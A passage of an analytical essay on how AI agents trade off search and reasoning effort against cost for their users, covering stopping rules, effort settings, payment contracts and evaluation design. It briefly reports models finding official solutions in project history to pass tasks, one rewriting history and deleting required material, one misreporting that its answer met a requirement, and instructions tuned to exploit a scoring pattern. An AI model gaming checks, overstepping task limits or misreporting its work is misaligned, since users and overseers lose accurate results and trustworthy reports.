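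Reasoning may explain part of the difference, but the puzzle also stated the odds, which an agent normally has to estimate. For a factual question, an agent should look something up if

chance of being right after looking × share of the reward left after the cost > chance of being right now

If searching reduces the reward by 10% and would make the agent 80% likely to be right, the agent can expect 72% of the full reward from searching. It should therefore search only if it is less than 72% sure of its current answer. But in Ding and colleagues' question-answering test, the model's stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average, so the model couldn't have applied this rule well. A statistical correction based on earlier questions reduced the error to about 3 points.

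Some agents search too much even when their tools work. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.62 searches per question where 0.36 would have been enough. The difference overstates how many searches the model could have avoided, because it counts every search after the model first had the right answer, and the model couldn't know that the answer was right. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that also stop too early because they underestimate what another search would add.

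The right limit also depends on what the agent can do instead of searching. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* considers an agent that has already sent its user a question and can keep searching until the reply comes. Suppose replying would take attention worth 50 cents to the user, and the expected delay would cost another 50 cents. A successful search saves that €1, so if each search costs 10 cents, the agent should continue while the next search has more than a 10% chance of success. Each failure lowers that chance, so the agent should stop after a set number of failed searches.

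### Should an agent search like a person?

If people search little because attention takes effort, an agent that needs less effort shouldn't copy them. Even in the basket game, where players and models faced the same fees, people earned well below the best strategy's 184 points. Cherep and colleagues use human behaviour as a baseline for how strongly nudges affect choices, but a model that matches this baseline still follows some bad nudges.

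According to *Framing the Default*, researchers have suggested that people keep a default because changing it takes effort, or because they read it as a recommendation. The first reason hardly applies to an agent that can check the alternatives for a cent. The second is a good reason only if whoever set the default has the user's interests in mind.

To see how much the cost of looking matters, suppose there is an unlimited supply of offers, each equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to €20. (*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) uses this kind of model, in which all options are alike beforehand, for drawing repeated answers from a language model.) If the best offer so far is worth y, another look improves on it by (20 − y)²/40 on average. A searcher who pays c per look should therefore stop at

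y = 20 − √(40c)

A person who needs five minutes to look at each offer and values their time at €6 an hour spends 50 cents' worth of time per offer. Their agent might spend 1 cent. The table compares the two stopping points at each cost per offer.

| Stops at an offer worth at least | Average number of looks | User's net gain at 1 cent per look | User's net gain at 50 cents per look |
|---|---|---|---|
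| €15.53 | 4.5 | €17.72 | €15.53 |
| €19.37 | 31.6 | €19.37 | €3.87 |

When each look at an offer costs a cent, an agent that stops where its user would have stopped gets the user €1.65 less than it could have. But each look may use the user's own money or time. A service might charge the user 50 cents per query, or the user might have to wait five minutes while the agent checks each offer. An agent that then searches as if looks were almost free leaves the user €11.66 worse off than one that stops where the user would.

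Searching too much loses about seven times as much here as searching too little, so an agent that doesn't know who pays for the search should stop closer to where people stop. It can search further once it knows that each look takes little of its user's time and money. The user's attention matters too, because an agent that checks 32 offers and then sends them all to its user to choose from leaves the user most of the work.

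## How much of its own effort an agent spends

Besides checking more offers, an agent can use more computing power by reasoning for longer before each step, calling more tools, checking its work more often, or running a larger, more expensive model.

### Who sets the level of effort

Many models have an effort setting, usually a scale from "none" or "low" to "extra high" or "max". The user or the app's developer picks a level. The provider decides what each level means, and training then determines how many tokens and tool calls the model uses on a particular task.

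Providers implement effort levels in different ways, as Sun and colleagues describe. OpenAI trained its open model gpt-oss to respond to an effort keyword in the prompt. Qwen3 has a reasoning budget and stops when it runs out. Kimi K3's developers penalised it in training for exceeding a token budget. The "high" setting may therefore differ greatly between models, and none of these methods guarantees that a model will solve every task at a higher level that it solves at a lower one.

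Users have to pick an effort level before they know how hard the task will be, and the models can't reliably choose one for them. Sun and colleagues asked models to read each task and choose the lowest level they expected to be enough to solve it. The models' choices did not consistently beat picking levels at random.

### What extra effort buys

Sun and colleagues tested eight models on 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions, 89 tasks in a computer terminal and 44 repairs to software projects. At each level of effort, the models attempted every mathematics problem ten times and every science question four times. They attempted each terminal task and repair only once per level, because these take many steps and cost much more.

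Raising the effort level usually raised the score. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 49% of the terminal tasks at low effort and 71% at extra high. But all eight models failed some terminal tasks at their highest level that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high, it solved five new terminal tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

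Some of these losses would occur even if effort made no difference. A model that solves a task 80% of the time at every level has a 16% chance of passing a single run at low effort and failing a single run at high effort. Sun and colleagues also examined DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, which has four runs per level, and found losses at about the rate that chance would produce. The results therefore don't show that extra reasoning makes a model worse at particular tasks, but a user who pays for the top level can still miss a solution that a lower level would have delivered.

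The clearest waste is on easy tasks. Sun and colleagues compared costs on the tasks that a model solved at every effort level, where extra effort can't have added a success. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, and smaller increases were common. On the software repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high.

Much of that increase came from longer runs. Sol took about 15 steps per repair at low effort and 28 at extra high, and a model rereads the task's history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a 10-step run reads 55,000 tokens in total and a 20-step run reads 210,000. For the same reason, turning reasoning off can raise the cost. On tasks it solved at every level, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 5 steps at low effort and over 21 with no reasoning, and the runs without reasoning cost more than four times as much.

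The user's time can cost more than the computing. Sun and colleagues valued waiting at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, which added about six minutes' wages to the cost of a repair by Sol at extra high effort and raised it from $1.24 to $4.62. The same wait costs only 60 cents for someone who values an hour at $6, and almost nothing if the user does something else in the meantime. The right level of effort for the agent therefore depends partly on how much the user minds waiting, which a provider's default setting can't reflect.

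Extra effort also changed how the models worked. In the original software repairs, the project's history sometimes contained the official solution, which GPT-5.6 Sol looked at in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. Sol solved 27 of the 44 tasks at low effort and 34 at extra high. After the researchers removed the history and blocked most internet access, it solved 26 at both levels. Sol's apparent gain from extra effort on these tasks may therefore have come entirely from finding the answers. Other models still improved with more effort under these restrictions. Kimi K3, for example, solved 24 tasks at low effort and 31 at its highest level.

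Models also checked their work more at higher effort, but not always against the right standard. In one terminal task, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level. At maximum effort it ran more checks but failed, because it rewrote the project's history and deleted something the test required.

### Starting low and escalating

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning level and retrying at the highest only if a check shows that the first attempt failed. Compared with always using the highest level, this reduced the median model's cost by 25.3% on the mathematics, 41.5% on the science questions and 15.5% on the corrected software repairs, even counting the failed first attempts. On the terminal tasks, it was cheaper for four models and more expensive for the other four, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cost 88% more.

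The policy could not have solved fewer tasks than the highest effort level alone, because the researchers combined existing runs and counted a task as solved if either run solved it. A second attempt also helps at any effort level, so a fairer comparison gives every policy two attempts, as the researchers did with the DeepSWE runs.

| First attempt, then retry after a failure | Sol: tasks solved | Sol: cost per task | Luna: tasks solved | Luna: cost per task |
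|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | 2.8% | $0.03 |
| Low, then extra high | 76.8% | $3.80 | 57.1% | $0.31 |
| Extra high, then extra high | 79.9% | $6.04 | 70.6% | $0.43 |

Whether it makes sense to start at low effort depends on the model and on what a solved task is worth. With Sol, starting at extra high effort instead solves about three more tasks per hundred and costs $2.25 more per task, so it is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth more than about $73. With Luna, the threshold is about 87 cents.

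All of this assumes that the check is always right. Suppose low effort costs €0.20 per task and solves 60 out of 100 tasks, and high effort costs €1 per task and solves half of the remaining 40. With a perfect check, the agent solves 80 tasks for €60. If the check misses half of the wrong answers, the agent retries only 20 tasks and solves 70 in total. The bill falls to €40, but 20 wrong answers pass the check. If the check instead rejects half of the right answers, the agent pays another €30 to redo tasks it had already solved.

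Choices about a person's effort rarely come with tests, as software often does. No test can show whether an hour in the waiting room was worth €4 to this user. The agent's own assessment isn't a safe substitute. In a terminal task about DNA, GPT-5.6 Sol's highest-effort run ended with a report that its answer met a numerical requirement, but the answer failed that requirement in the external test.

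Even without a check, an agent can decide whether more reasoning is worth the effort the same way it decides whether to ask its user a question.

### Does promising a reward help?

People usually work harder when they earn more, and some users promise their chatbots tips, hoping for a similar effect. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in 23 models with eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting zeros. Each model did each task 20 times under each version of the instructions.

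The models got 68.1% of the answers right when told there was no pay and 68.6% when promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either. Some of the paper's p-values are above 1, which is impossible, but each percentage is based on 3,680 answers, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that models have no effort to adjust, because each request triggers a fixed computation. I don't think their experiment shows this. It limited every answer to 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, and already set effort to high on models with an adjustable setting. A model that responded to the promise of money by reasoning for longer would soon have reached the limit. The paper reports token use only for the neutral instructions, so we can't tell whether the promise changed it. Several tasks also left little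 room for improvement, since the models got every addition right without any promise.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that promises change some of what models do. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. When a model was given the same choice between two tasks twice and picked the same one both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. The researchers stopped the models after they stated their choice, before they did the work.

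Higher ratings also correlated with longer answers (0.18 to 0.30) and with answers that another language model judged to show more effort (0.31 to 0.44). The type of task could explain these correlations. It accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings, and a model asked to count to a billion will probably give both a low rating and a short answer. So the ratings may reflect what a model has learned about tedious tasks rather than a separate motivation that drives its effort.

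The promises give a cleaner test, because Nahum and colleagues added the same sentence to different tasks. Offering $1,000 for success raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose the task, but had mixed effects on judged effort and performance. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference had more consistent effects, lowering its performance, its judged effort and the length of its answers. But the discouraging sentence also included the phrase "no point in trying hard", which a model could treat as an instruction.

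The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because one measured whether answers to puzzles were correct and the other mostly measured choices, length and apparent effort on open-ended tasks. Belotti and colleagues also didn't test discouragement. Where the studies overlap, neither found that promising money reliably improves performance, so a user who wants a more careful answer is better off changing the effort setting than offering a tip.

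### Costly effort that helps a teammate

A stated reward can have a large effect when it indicates which action a model should take. Malenfant (2026) tested this in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a game in which agents can spend effort to help one another. Each agent picks from a list of options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and only a teammate can find out which. A teammate that checks loses 0.10 points and the chance to earn 0.35 points by answering a question of its own. It can then post a warning.

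In the basic version of the game, GPT-5.6 Sol always looked up the information. The rate was 90% for Claude Opus 4.8, 51% for Muse Spark 1.1 and 27% for Claude Fable 5. The small model Gemma-2-2B looked it up 78% of the time, but the information reached its teammate only 9% of the time. Such failures are easy to mistake for selfishness, as are answers the game rejects for being in the wrong format.

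Malenfant therefore simplified the choice. Scripted teammates always used the information correctly, so a lookup was certain to earn the team 1 point. The experiment varied how much of that point went to the agent that did the lookup. If a lookup deducts 0.10 points from the agent, the agent gains more from it than from its own question only when its share is above 45%. At a share of 40%, the agent gets 0.30 points for the lookup after the deduction, compared with 0.35 for its own question. It loses 0.05 points by helping, but the team as a whole gains 0.55.

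Sol's choices almost exactly maximized its own score. It always did the lookup when its share was just above the break-even point and never when it was just below. The open-weight model Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved similarly. But Fable 5 did the lookup in 98% of the cases where helping reduced its own score, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46%. Both could correctly identify which choice earned them more, and they sometimes mentioned protecting the teammate in their written reasons.

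Fable's result didn't generalise well to the full game, where the same model rarely helped. A guaranteed benefit may have made helping more attractive, or the simpler format may have made it easier. Either way, we can't call a model generous or selfish with its effort without specifying the setting.

It's also not obvious which behaviour a user should want. A company whose agents all work on one project would prefer Fable's choices in the simplified game. But if each agent works for a different person and the points stand for that person's money, an agent that pays to help the others is spending its user's money without permission. Sol's behaviour is more predictable, but it requires whoever designs the rewards to get the shares right.

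### When the agent pays for its own tokens

The points in Malenfant's game were only numbers in a prompt, but a business that buys its own computing, as in Sreenivas and Larson's model, faces real costs and rewards.

They assume that the value of a result rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off:

value = A(1 − e^(−kx))

Here x is the number of tokens, A is the most the result could be worth, and k sets how quickly the value approaches A. The agent receives a share α of the value and pays c for each token, so its profit is

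αA(1 − e^(−kx)) − cx

The agent keeps going until one more token adds as much to its income as it costs, which happens when αAke^(−kx) = c. Solving for x gives

x = ln(αAk/c) / k

Setting α to 1 in the same formula gives the efficient number of tokens, which maximises the combined gain of user and agent. The agent stops ln(1/α)/k tokens short of that. This shortfall doesn't depend on the price of tokens or the value of the task, so cheaper computing makes the agent use more tokens but leaves the shortfall the same. The formula holds only if α is above c/(Ak). Otherwise the agent spends nothing, because even the first token would lose it money.

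Suppose an assistant looks for a better refund. The result is worth up to €1, k is 0.1 per thousand tokens, and a thousand tokens cost 1 cent.

| Agent's share of the value | Tokens spent | Value of the result | User keeps | User's and agent's gain together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23,000 | 90 cents | 0 cents | 67 cents |
| 50% | 16,100 | 80 cents | 40 cents | 64 cents |
| 32% | 11,500 | 68 cents | 47 cents | 57 cents |
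| 10% or less | 0 | 0 cents | 0 cents | 0 cents |

An agent that receives half the value stops about 6,900 tokens short of the efficient number. That saves it 7 cents but makes the result worth 10 cents less, so the agent and the user together lose 3 cents. The user does best by offering the agent about 32% of the value, so they wouldn't choose the efficient arrangement. In this model, the share that is best for the user to offer always leads the agent to spend exactly half the efficient number of tokens.

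Sreenivas and Larson fitted this kind of curve to six small open models answering mathematics and general knowledge questions. Their estimates for mathematics imply that, at a share of one half, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model would stop about 150 tokens per question short of the efficient amount, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about 950 short. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rises more slowly with each token, so it stops further below the efficient amount at the same share. It also needs about 1,000 tokens before it gets anything right, which raises the share the agent needs to break even.

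A low share can also lead the agent to use a worse model. In one example, the agent chooses between a small Llama model and a larger one that costs four times as much per token. The theory predicts that it will switch to the larger one at a share of about 37%, and an algorithm that learned by trial and error switched at 41%. A user who offers 30% therefore gets a weaker model as well as fewer tokens, and can't see which model the agent used or how many tokens it spent.

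When three larger language models made these decisions instead and were told to maximise profit, they all used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable. An actual agent might therefore stop even earlier than the formula suggests, though the test covered only one pair of models and 200 rounds.

### Paying per token, per task or by result

Paying by the token avoids this shortfall but rewards needless reasoning. If the user pays 1.5 cents per thousand tokens and each thousand costs the agent 1 cent, the agent earns half a cent on every extra thousand. A flat fee per task gives the agent no reason to spend tokens. The table applies these contracts to the same refund search.

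| Payment | Tokens spent | Value of the result | User's gain | Agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 cents per thousand tokens, agent uses twice the efficient amount | 46,000 | 99 cents | 30 cents | 23 cents |
| 1.5 cents per thousand tokens, user sets the best limit | 19,000 | 85 cents | 57 cents | 9 cents |
| 40 cents per task | 0 | 0 cents | −40 cents | 40 cents |
| Half the value of the result | 16,000 | 80 cents | 40 cents | 24 cents |
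| All of the value, after paying the user 40 cents | 23,000 | 90 cents | 40 cents | 27 cents |

Payment per token works best for the user in this example if the user can set the right limit. An effort setting is meant to let users do this. But to choose the limit of 19,000 tokens, the user has to know how quickly the result improves with more tokens, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that neither users nor models can judge this from the task description. If the user lets the agent decide how many tokens to spend, the user's gain can fall by almost half.

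The flat fee isn't as bad in practice as in the table, because an agent that returned nothing would soon lose its customers. It has to do enough to look acceptable. This protects users from poor work they can recognise, such as a booking for the wrong day, but not from omissions they wouldn't notice, such as a better refund the agent didn't mention. A flat fee also encourages the agent to turn down difficult tasks. Monthly subscriptions have the same problem, since each extra token costs the provider money and earns it nothing until the user considers cancelling.

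Paying by result gives the agent a reason to do well, but someone has to measure the result. Sreenivas and Larson show that a fixed cost of checking doesn't change the best share to offer, though it can make the contract not worth offering. In the example, a user who offers 32% keeps 47 cents before subtracting the cost of checking. If their time is worth €6 an hour and checking takes more than about five minutes, they would be better off without the agent.

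The agent may also meet the measure without doing the intended work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it found the official solutions. In another example, from Malenfant, an automatic method rewrote Muse Spark's instructions to raise the game's score. The team's success rose from 22% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51% to almost zero. A customer paying by result would have been satisfied, but the new instructions relied on a pattern in the game, where the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed the pattern, the team succeeded only 12.5% of the time, and it never succeeded when the pattern was reversed.

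The arrangement in the last row of the table removes the shortfall. The agent pays the user 40 cents in advance and keeps whatever the search brings in, so it does best by spending the efficient amount of effort. Compared with sharing the value equally, the user is no worse off and the agent gains 3 cents. This can work for a refund, which the agent can collect, but not for a shorter wait or a quieter afternoon, which only the user can enjoy and value.

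### The model and its provider

These contracts pay the company that sells tokens or the business that runs the agent, not the model, so the model's own income doesn't explain long-winded reasoning. Its training may have rewarded long reasoning, or the user may have asked for it by choosing the highest setting.

A large bill is therefore weak evidence that a provider is padding its charges. Some training methods push the other way, such as the penalty for long runs that Kimi K3's developers used. A provider that sells tokens does gain when a model uses more of them, at least until customers leave for a cheaper one. We should look for that interest in the choices the provider makes directly, such as the default level of effort and whether customers can see the reasoning they pay for. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each level controls.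 (Most of the team works at Together AI, which sells access to the open-weight models in the study, though the finding that customers often buy more computing than they need hardly helps a company that sells it.)

A company that bills by the token earns more when the model reasons for longer, while one that charges a subscription for the same model earns less. To separate the model's behaviour from the company's interest, a researcher could give both services the same tasks with the same model, instructions and effort setting. If the service that bills by the token consistently used more tokens, the difference would have to come from how the companies run the model. For open-weight models, researchers could also run the model themselves and compare its token counts with those on the bill.

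## How to test whether an agent's choices match the principal's

A researcher can check token counts against a bill, but no record shows whether accepting an hour's wait was right for a particular user. The researcher has to get that answer from the user, then check whether the agent gives the same one.

### What counts as a right answer

The tester should choose the standard before seeing any results, because the same agent can do well by one standard and badly by another, as Marta's case showed.

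If the standard is what users choose, the tester compares the agent's choices with the users' later decisions. If the standard is what users say, the tester checks whether the agent follows their instructions, including in cases the instructions don't mention. A welfare standard requires more data because, as Zhang and colleagues note, welfare depends on the user's preferences and the available alternatives as well as on the action taken. The tester therefore also has to record the offers the agent declined or never opened.

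Users' later choices are usually the most practical standard. To allow for impatience, the tester can make users the same offer the day before the wait and again just before it starts, and report how well the agent matches each answer. After the wait, the tester can also ask users whether they would accept the offer again.

### Collecting the principal's own decisions

The lottery experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* is a good template, partly because subjects didn't know that their second set of choices would be used to grade the agents. If they had known, they might have chosen to match their instructions.

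To make the choices real, the researchers paid out one lottery decision, drawn at random from four sets of 13. The subject made one set and agents made the other three, so each of the subject's own graded choices had a 1 in 52 chance of counting. That may be enough for lotteries, but it's risky in a test of effort. Reddinger's participants showed little of their temptation to postpone work when a decision had a one-in-ten chance of counting. A test of waiting should therefore ask fewer questions, give each a much higher chance of counting, and make people sit through the wait they accepted.

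The second set should include some offers that require more effort than any in the first, since an agent that has seen only short waits can badly misjudge long ones. It should also repeat a few offers from the first set to measure how consistently the user chooses.

### Running the agent as people would use it

The agent should have the same information and tools in the test that it would have in real use. If it normally reads the user's calendar, the test should include a calendar. If it normally has to estimate how long a wait will be, the prompt shouldn't state the length. The agent should also carry out the task rather than only evaluate a proposed action, because a model's evaluation of an action can differ from what it does.

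*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured this difference for ten models. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios about whether an agent should go ahead, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent could move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. In one test, models judged a proposed action. In another, they received 48 of the scenarios as tasks and had to act with simulated tools.

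All ten models asked the user less often when doing tasks than when making judgments. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of its tasks. The two tests differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action, so the cause is unclear. But a tester who relied on the judgments would have greatly overestimated how often the models would ask users questions.

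If the agent asks a question, the tester needs to have a reply ready that answers it. Pochampally replied to every question with the same approval. As a result, the agent acted after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of the questions about timing. In a test of waiting, the reply should come from the user or from answers the user gave beforehand.

Automatic scoring can also mislead. A rule that required every detail of a tool call to match accepted 600 of 1,011 calls to the right tool, but two human reviewers who checked a sample estimated that about 94% to 96% of calls carried out the intended action. Most of the apparent errors were formatting differences, so someone should check a sample by hand.

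The tester should present each offer several times, in several wordings, and reverse the order of the answer options in half of the runs. Across five ways of asking the same questions, how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's rate varied by only 4.2. Repeating a single prompt would not have revealed this, so the tester should report the variation between wordings separately from the variation between runs of the same wording.

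### What to compare it with

An agent's match rate means little without a baseline. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, even an agent that knew nothing about the subject matched 65% of the subject's choices. The test should therefore also include a generic agent with the same model and tools, and an agent that follows a trivial rule such as declining everything.

After looking at the benchmark, Pochampally wrote a trivial rule that picked its answer by searching for certain words. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. The benchmark also contains 48 pairs of scenarios designed to differ in one important respect, such as whether the user can undo the action. But the rule changed its answer in only nine of these pairs, while the models responded in the expected direction in 46% to 71% of them.

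Such pairs are easy to build for effort. The tester can offer €8 for a 20-minute wait and €8 for a 60-minute wait, with everything else the same, and then compare how much the agent's answer changes with how much the user's does. An agent that gives the same answer to both may match its user, since some users would do that too. An agent can also respond more strongly than people do. When the user hadn't requested an action, the models in *DelegationBench* became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to take it, while the annotators' support for it fell only from 81% to 53%.

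Human surrogates are a more demanding comparison, though they are often wrong too. The tester can ask the user's partner or a close friend to predict the same held-back choices, then score their predictions the same way as the agent's. It also helps to have a stranger make the predictions from exactly the information the agent had. If the stranger does much better, the agent has used the information poorly. If both do badly, the information was probably inadequate.

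### Checks that need no human data

An evaluator can detect some errors without knowing anything about the user. The table lists four checks for these errors and the cases in which failing a check might be reasonable.

| Check | Example of a failure | Possible excuse |
|---|---|---|
| More reward should never reduce acceptance | Accepts €9.37 for an hour but refuses €10 | The larger offer looks like a scam |
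| More effort should never raise acceptance | Refuses €8 for one hour but accepts it for two | The user enjoys the effort, as on a mountain walk |
| The agent should accept free gains | Refuses €5 for no wait at all | Something suggests a hidden cost |
| Prices should add up | Wants €6 for one hour and €14 for two, but would extend the first hour for €3 | The user's circumstances changed during the first hour |

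Models' judgements can fail the last kind of check. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that a model's valuations of single items and its comparisons between pairs of offers don't fit one stable scale in dollars.

*People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* suggests that raising a wage makes a job more attractive at first, but that extreme pay can put people off because of the same suspicion that makes them refuse free money. If an agent refuses a very high reward, the tester can separate suspicion from error by adding an explanation for the reward, for example that an overbooked clinic is paying patients to give up their slots. An agent that refused only out of suspicion should then become more willing to accept.

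Randomness in the agent's choices complicates these checks. Suppose an agent accepts €5 for a wait 60% of the time and €6 for the same wait 70% of the time, which is sensible. If a test runs each offer five times, the agent will accept €5 more often than €6 in about a quarter of tests. A small reversal is therefore weak evidence of inconsistency, while accepting €9.37 in every run and refusing €10 in every run is strong evidence.

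Passing the checks doesn't show that an agent chooses well. An agent that accepts every offer would pass the first three, even for a user who never wants to wait.

### Agreement and utility loss

Once the tester has the user's answers, the obvious score is the share of decisions on which the agent and the user agree, but this score treats all mistakes as equal. Suppose a user counts each hour of waiting as a €10 cost, and two agents decide on the same ten offers.

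| Offer | User's gain from accepting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 for 1 hour | −€8 | Declines | Declines |
| €6 for 1 hour | −€4 | Declines | Declines |
| €9.50 for 1 hour | −€0.50 | **Accepts** | Declines |
| €10.50 for 1 hour | €0.50 | **Declines** | Accepts |
| €15 for 1 hour | €5 | Accepts | Accepts |
| €20 for 1 hour | €10 | Accepts | Accepts |
| €12 for 2 hours | −€8 | Declines | Declines |
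| €30 for 2 hours | €10 | Accepts | Accepts |
| €1 for 5 hours | −€49 | Declines | **Accepts** |
| €60 for 5 hours | €10 | Accepts | Accepts |

Agent A makes two mistakes and agrees with the user 80% of the time, while Agent B makes one and agrees 90% of the time. But A's mistakes cost the user €1 in total, and B's costs €49. A perfect agent would have gained the user €35.50 from these offers, so A gains them €34.50, and B leaves them €13.50 worse off than if it had declined every offer.

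Dividing the loss by the possible gain makes tests with different stakes easier to compare. A loses about 3% of the possible gain and B about 138%. The agreement rate is easier to inflate. If the tester adds 90 obviously good or bad offers and both agents get them right, agreement rises to 98% for A and 99% for B, but B's total loss is still 49 times A's.

Utility loss is harder to measure, because the tester needs to know the user's price as well as their answers. The earlier estimate from five answers had a range of several euros, too wide to show that accepting €9.50 was a mistake. This uncertainty matters least where the loss is small. B would still be wrong at any plausible estimate of the user's price.

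A small test can easily miss rare mistakes. If an agent accepts a terrible offer once in every hundred typical offers, there is an 82% chance that it won't do so in a test of 20. The tester should deliberately include extreme offers, then weight the results by how often users receive each kind of offer.

The tester can look for the cause of a loss by asking the agent what it thinks the user's price is. If B answers €0.10 an hour, it has misjudged the user. If it answers €10, it hasn't acted on its own estimate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) uses similar checks on agents whose reports influence whether a user delegates to them. When the agent stated how it expected the user to respond, it gave up 18.1% of what the best response would have secured, mostly by not acting on its own expectations. When it stated how much each possible report was worth to it, it followed those values 95.2% of the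 time. The diagnosis can therefore depend on which estimate the tester asks for. Asking may also change the agent's choice, so the tester should ask these questions in separate runs.

### How consistent the principal is

People don't always give the same answer twice, and a model simulating them can be much more consistent than they are. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares 200 people's answers with those they gave two weeks apart. The participants gave the same answer to 80% of questions from a social survey but made the same choice in only 53% of economic games. When Claude Opus 5.5 simulated the same people twice, it repeated its answers about 95% of the time on the survey and 88% in the games.

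For effort, the evidence on consistency is mixed and comes from small groups. Escobar and colleagues found correlations of 0.43 to 0.73 between sessions of their walking task. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* reports a correlation of about 0.80 for the price of mental effort. These correlations show whether the same people remain the most reluctant, but they do not show whether everyone has changed by the same amount. If all users wanted €5 more on the second occasion, the correlation would be perfect but many decisions would change.

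Individual estimates are still useful. In *A common alteration in effort-based decision-making*, 30 people did an effort task twice, about a week apart, and each person's estimates from one session predicted their choices in the other better than group averages did.

A user's inconsistency limits how often any agent can agree with them. If a user answers the same yes-or-no offers twice and gives the same answer 80% of the time, the limit is between 80% and 89%, depending on how the inconsistency is spread across offers. It is 80% if the user always answers 60% of the offers the same way and is equally likely to say yes or no to the rest. It is 89% if the user gives their usual answer to each offer 89% of the time, because they then repeat themselves about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), while an agent that always gives the usual answer agrees 89% of the time. This assumes that the answers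 vary independently. Users who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are.

A report of such a test should give the agent's rate of agreement with the user alongside the user's rate of agreement with their own choices in an earlier session, because the agent's rate is less informative alone. It should also state the time between the two sessions. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) allows this kind of comparison because it uses a dataset in which 2,058 Americans repeated 17 tasks. Suppose a generic agent that knows nothing about the user agrees with them on 65% of offers, a personalised agent agrees on 75%, and the user agrees with their own earlier choices on 80%. The personalised agent has then closed two-thirds of the gap between the generic agent and the user's own consistency.

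A user whose price for a task is €10 may well accept €9.80 one day and refuse it another, but this inconsistency matters little because the two choices differ in value to the user by only 20 cents. Inconsistency matters more when the price itself has changed. *Day-to-day fluctuations in motivation drive effort-based decision-making* followed people through repeated effort games over 15 days and, as its title indicates, links their choices to how motivated they were that day. If a user wants €10 on a good day and €25 on a bad one, the average suits neither day. The tester should collect choices on several days and score the agent against the user's price on the day of the offer.

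### Tendency, reliability and competency

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) introduces the litmus test, which tests models on trade-offs that have no single right answer. It produces three scores. The litmus score measures which way a model leans, the reliability score measures how consistently it leans that way, and the competency score measures whether it can do the task when told exactly what to aim for.

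One of their tests concerns patience. The model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers varied the later sum and asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the answers half the time. The litmus score is the annual interest rate that best fits the model's choices. At 5%, for example, the break-even sum in a year is $105.13, so a user should take $106 in a year over $100 now, but not $105.

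Reliability is 1 minus the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the model's choices and those of someone who applied that interest rate perfectly. If a model chooses consistently for 16 of 20 possible sums and is evenly split on the other four, its average distance is 0.10 and its reliability is 0.90. A model that answered at random would score 0.50, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between random and perfect.

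The competency test gives the model the user's interest rate and questions about sums just above and below the break-even point. Each of the 15 models that took it answered at least 94% of the questions correctly, so they could apply a user's rate when given one. In the main test, where they weren't given one, their interest rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In another test, models assigned tasks to four workers over 30 rounds and had to balance a company's revenue against equal pay. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 for competency but 0.65 for reliability. It strongly favoured revenue in some runs and leaned towards equality in others, so without the reliability score, its average would wrongly suggest a stable preference.

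Fish and colleagues also ran the patience test with 36 different names for the user, which had no significant effect on six models. The scores might still change with the test's format or language, which affected other models' answers much more.

### An effort version

A litmus test for effort could have a model choose for a user between going in now and waiting 15 minutes to five hours for a payment. The range of payments should extend well beyond any plausible price for the wait, or the test won't distinguish between models whose prices fall outside it.

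An effort test should estimate a separate price for each length of wait, for example with the logistic curve from the waiting-room study, and then check whether the prices rise sensibly. Fitting one hourly rate to all the waits would penalise a model for sensibly requiring more for the second hour than for the first. Something similar happened in the patience test, where Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 for reliability at each time horizon but 0.84 overall, partly because it was less patient over one month.

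To test competency, the prompt could state that the user wants €6 an hour and offer either €5.50 or €6.50. A harder version would give the model a record of earlier visits, from which it must infer that visits promised to take one hour usually take three. A model that passes only the first version can apply a stated hourly rate but can't estimate effort.

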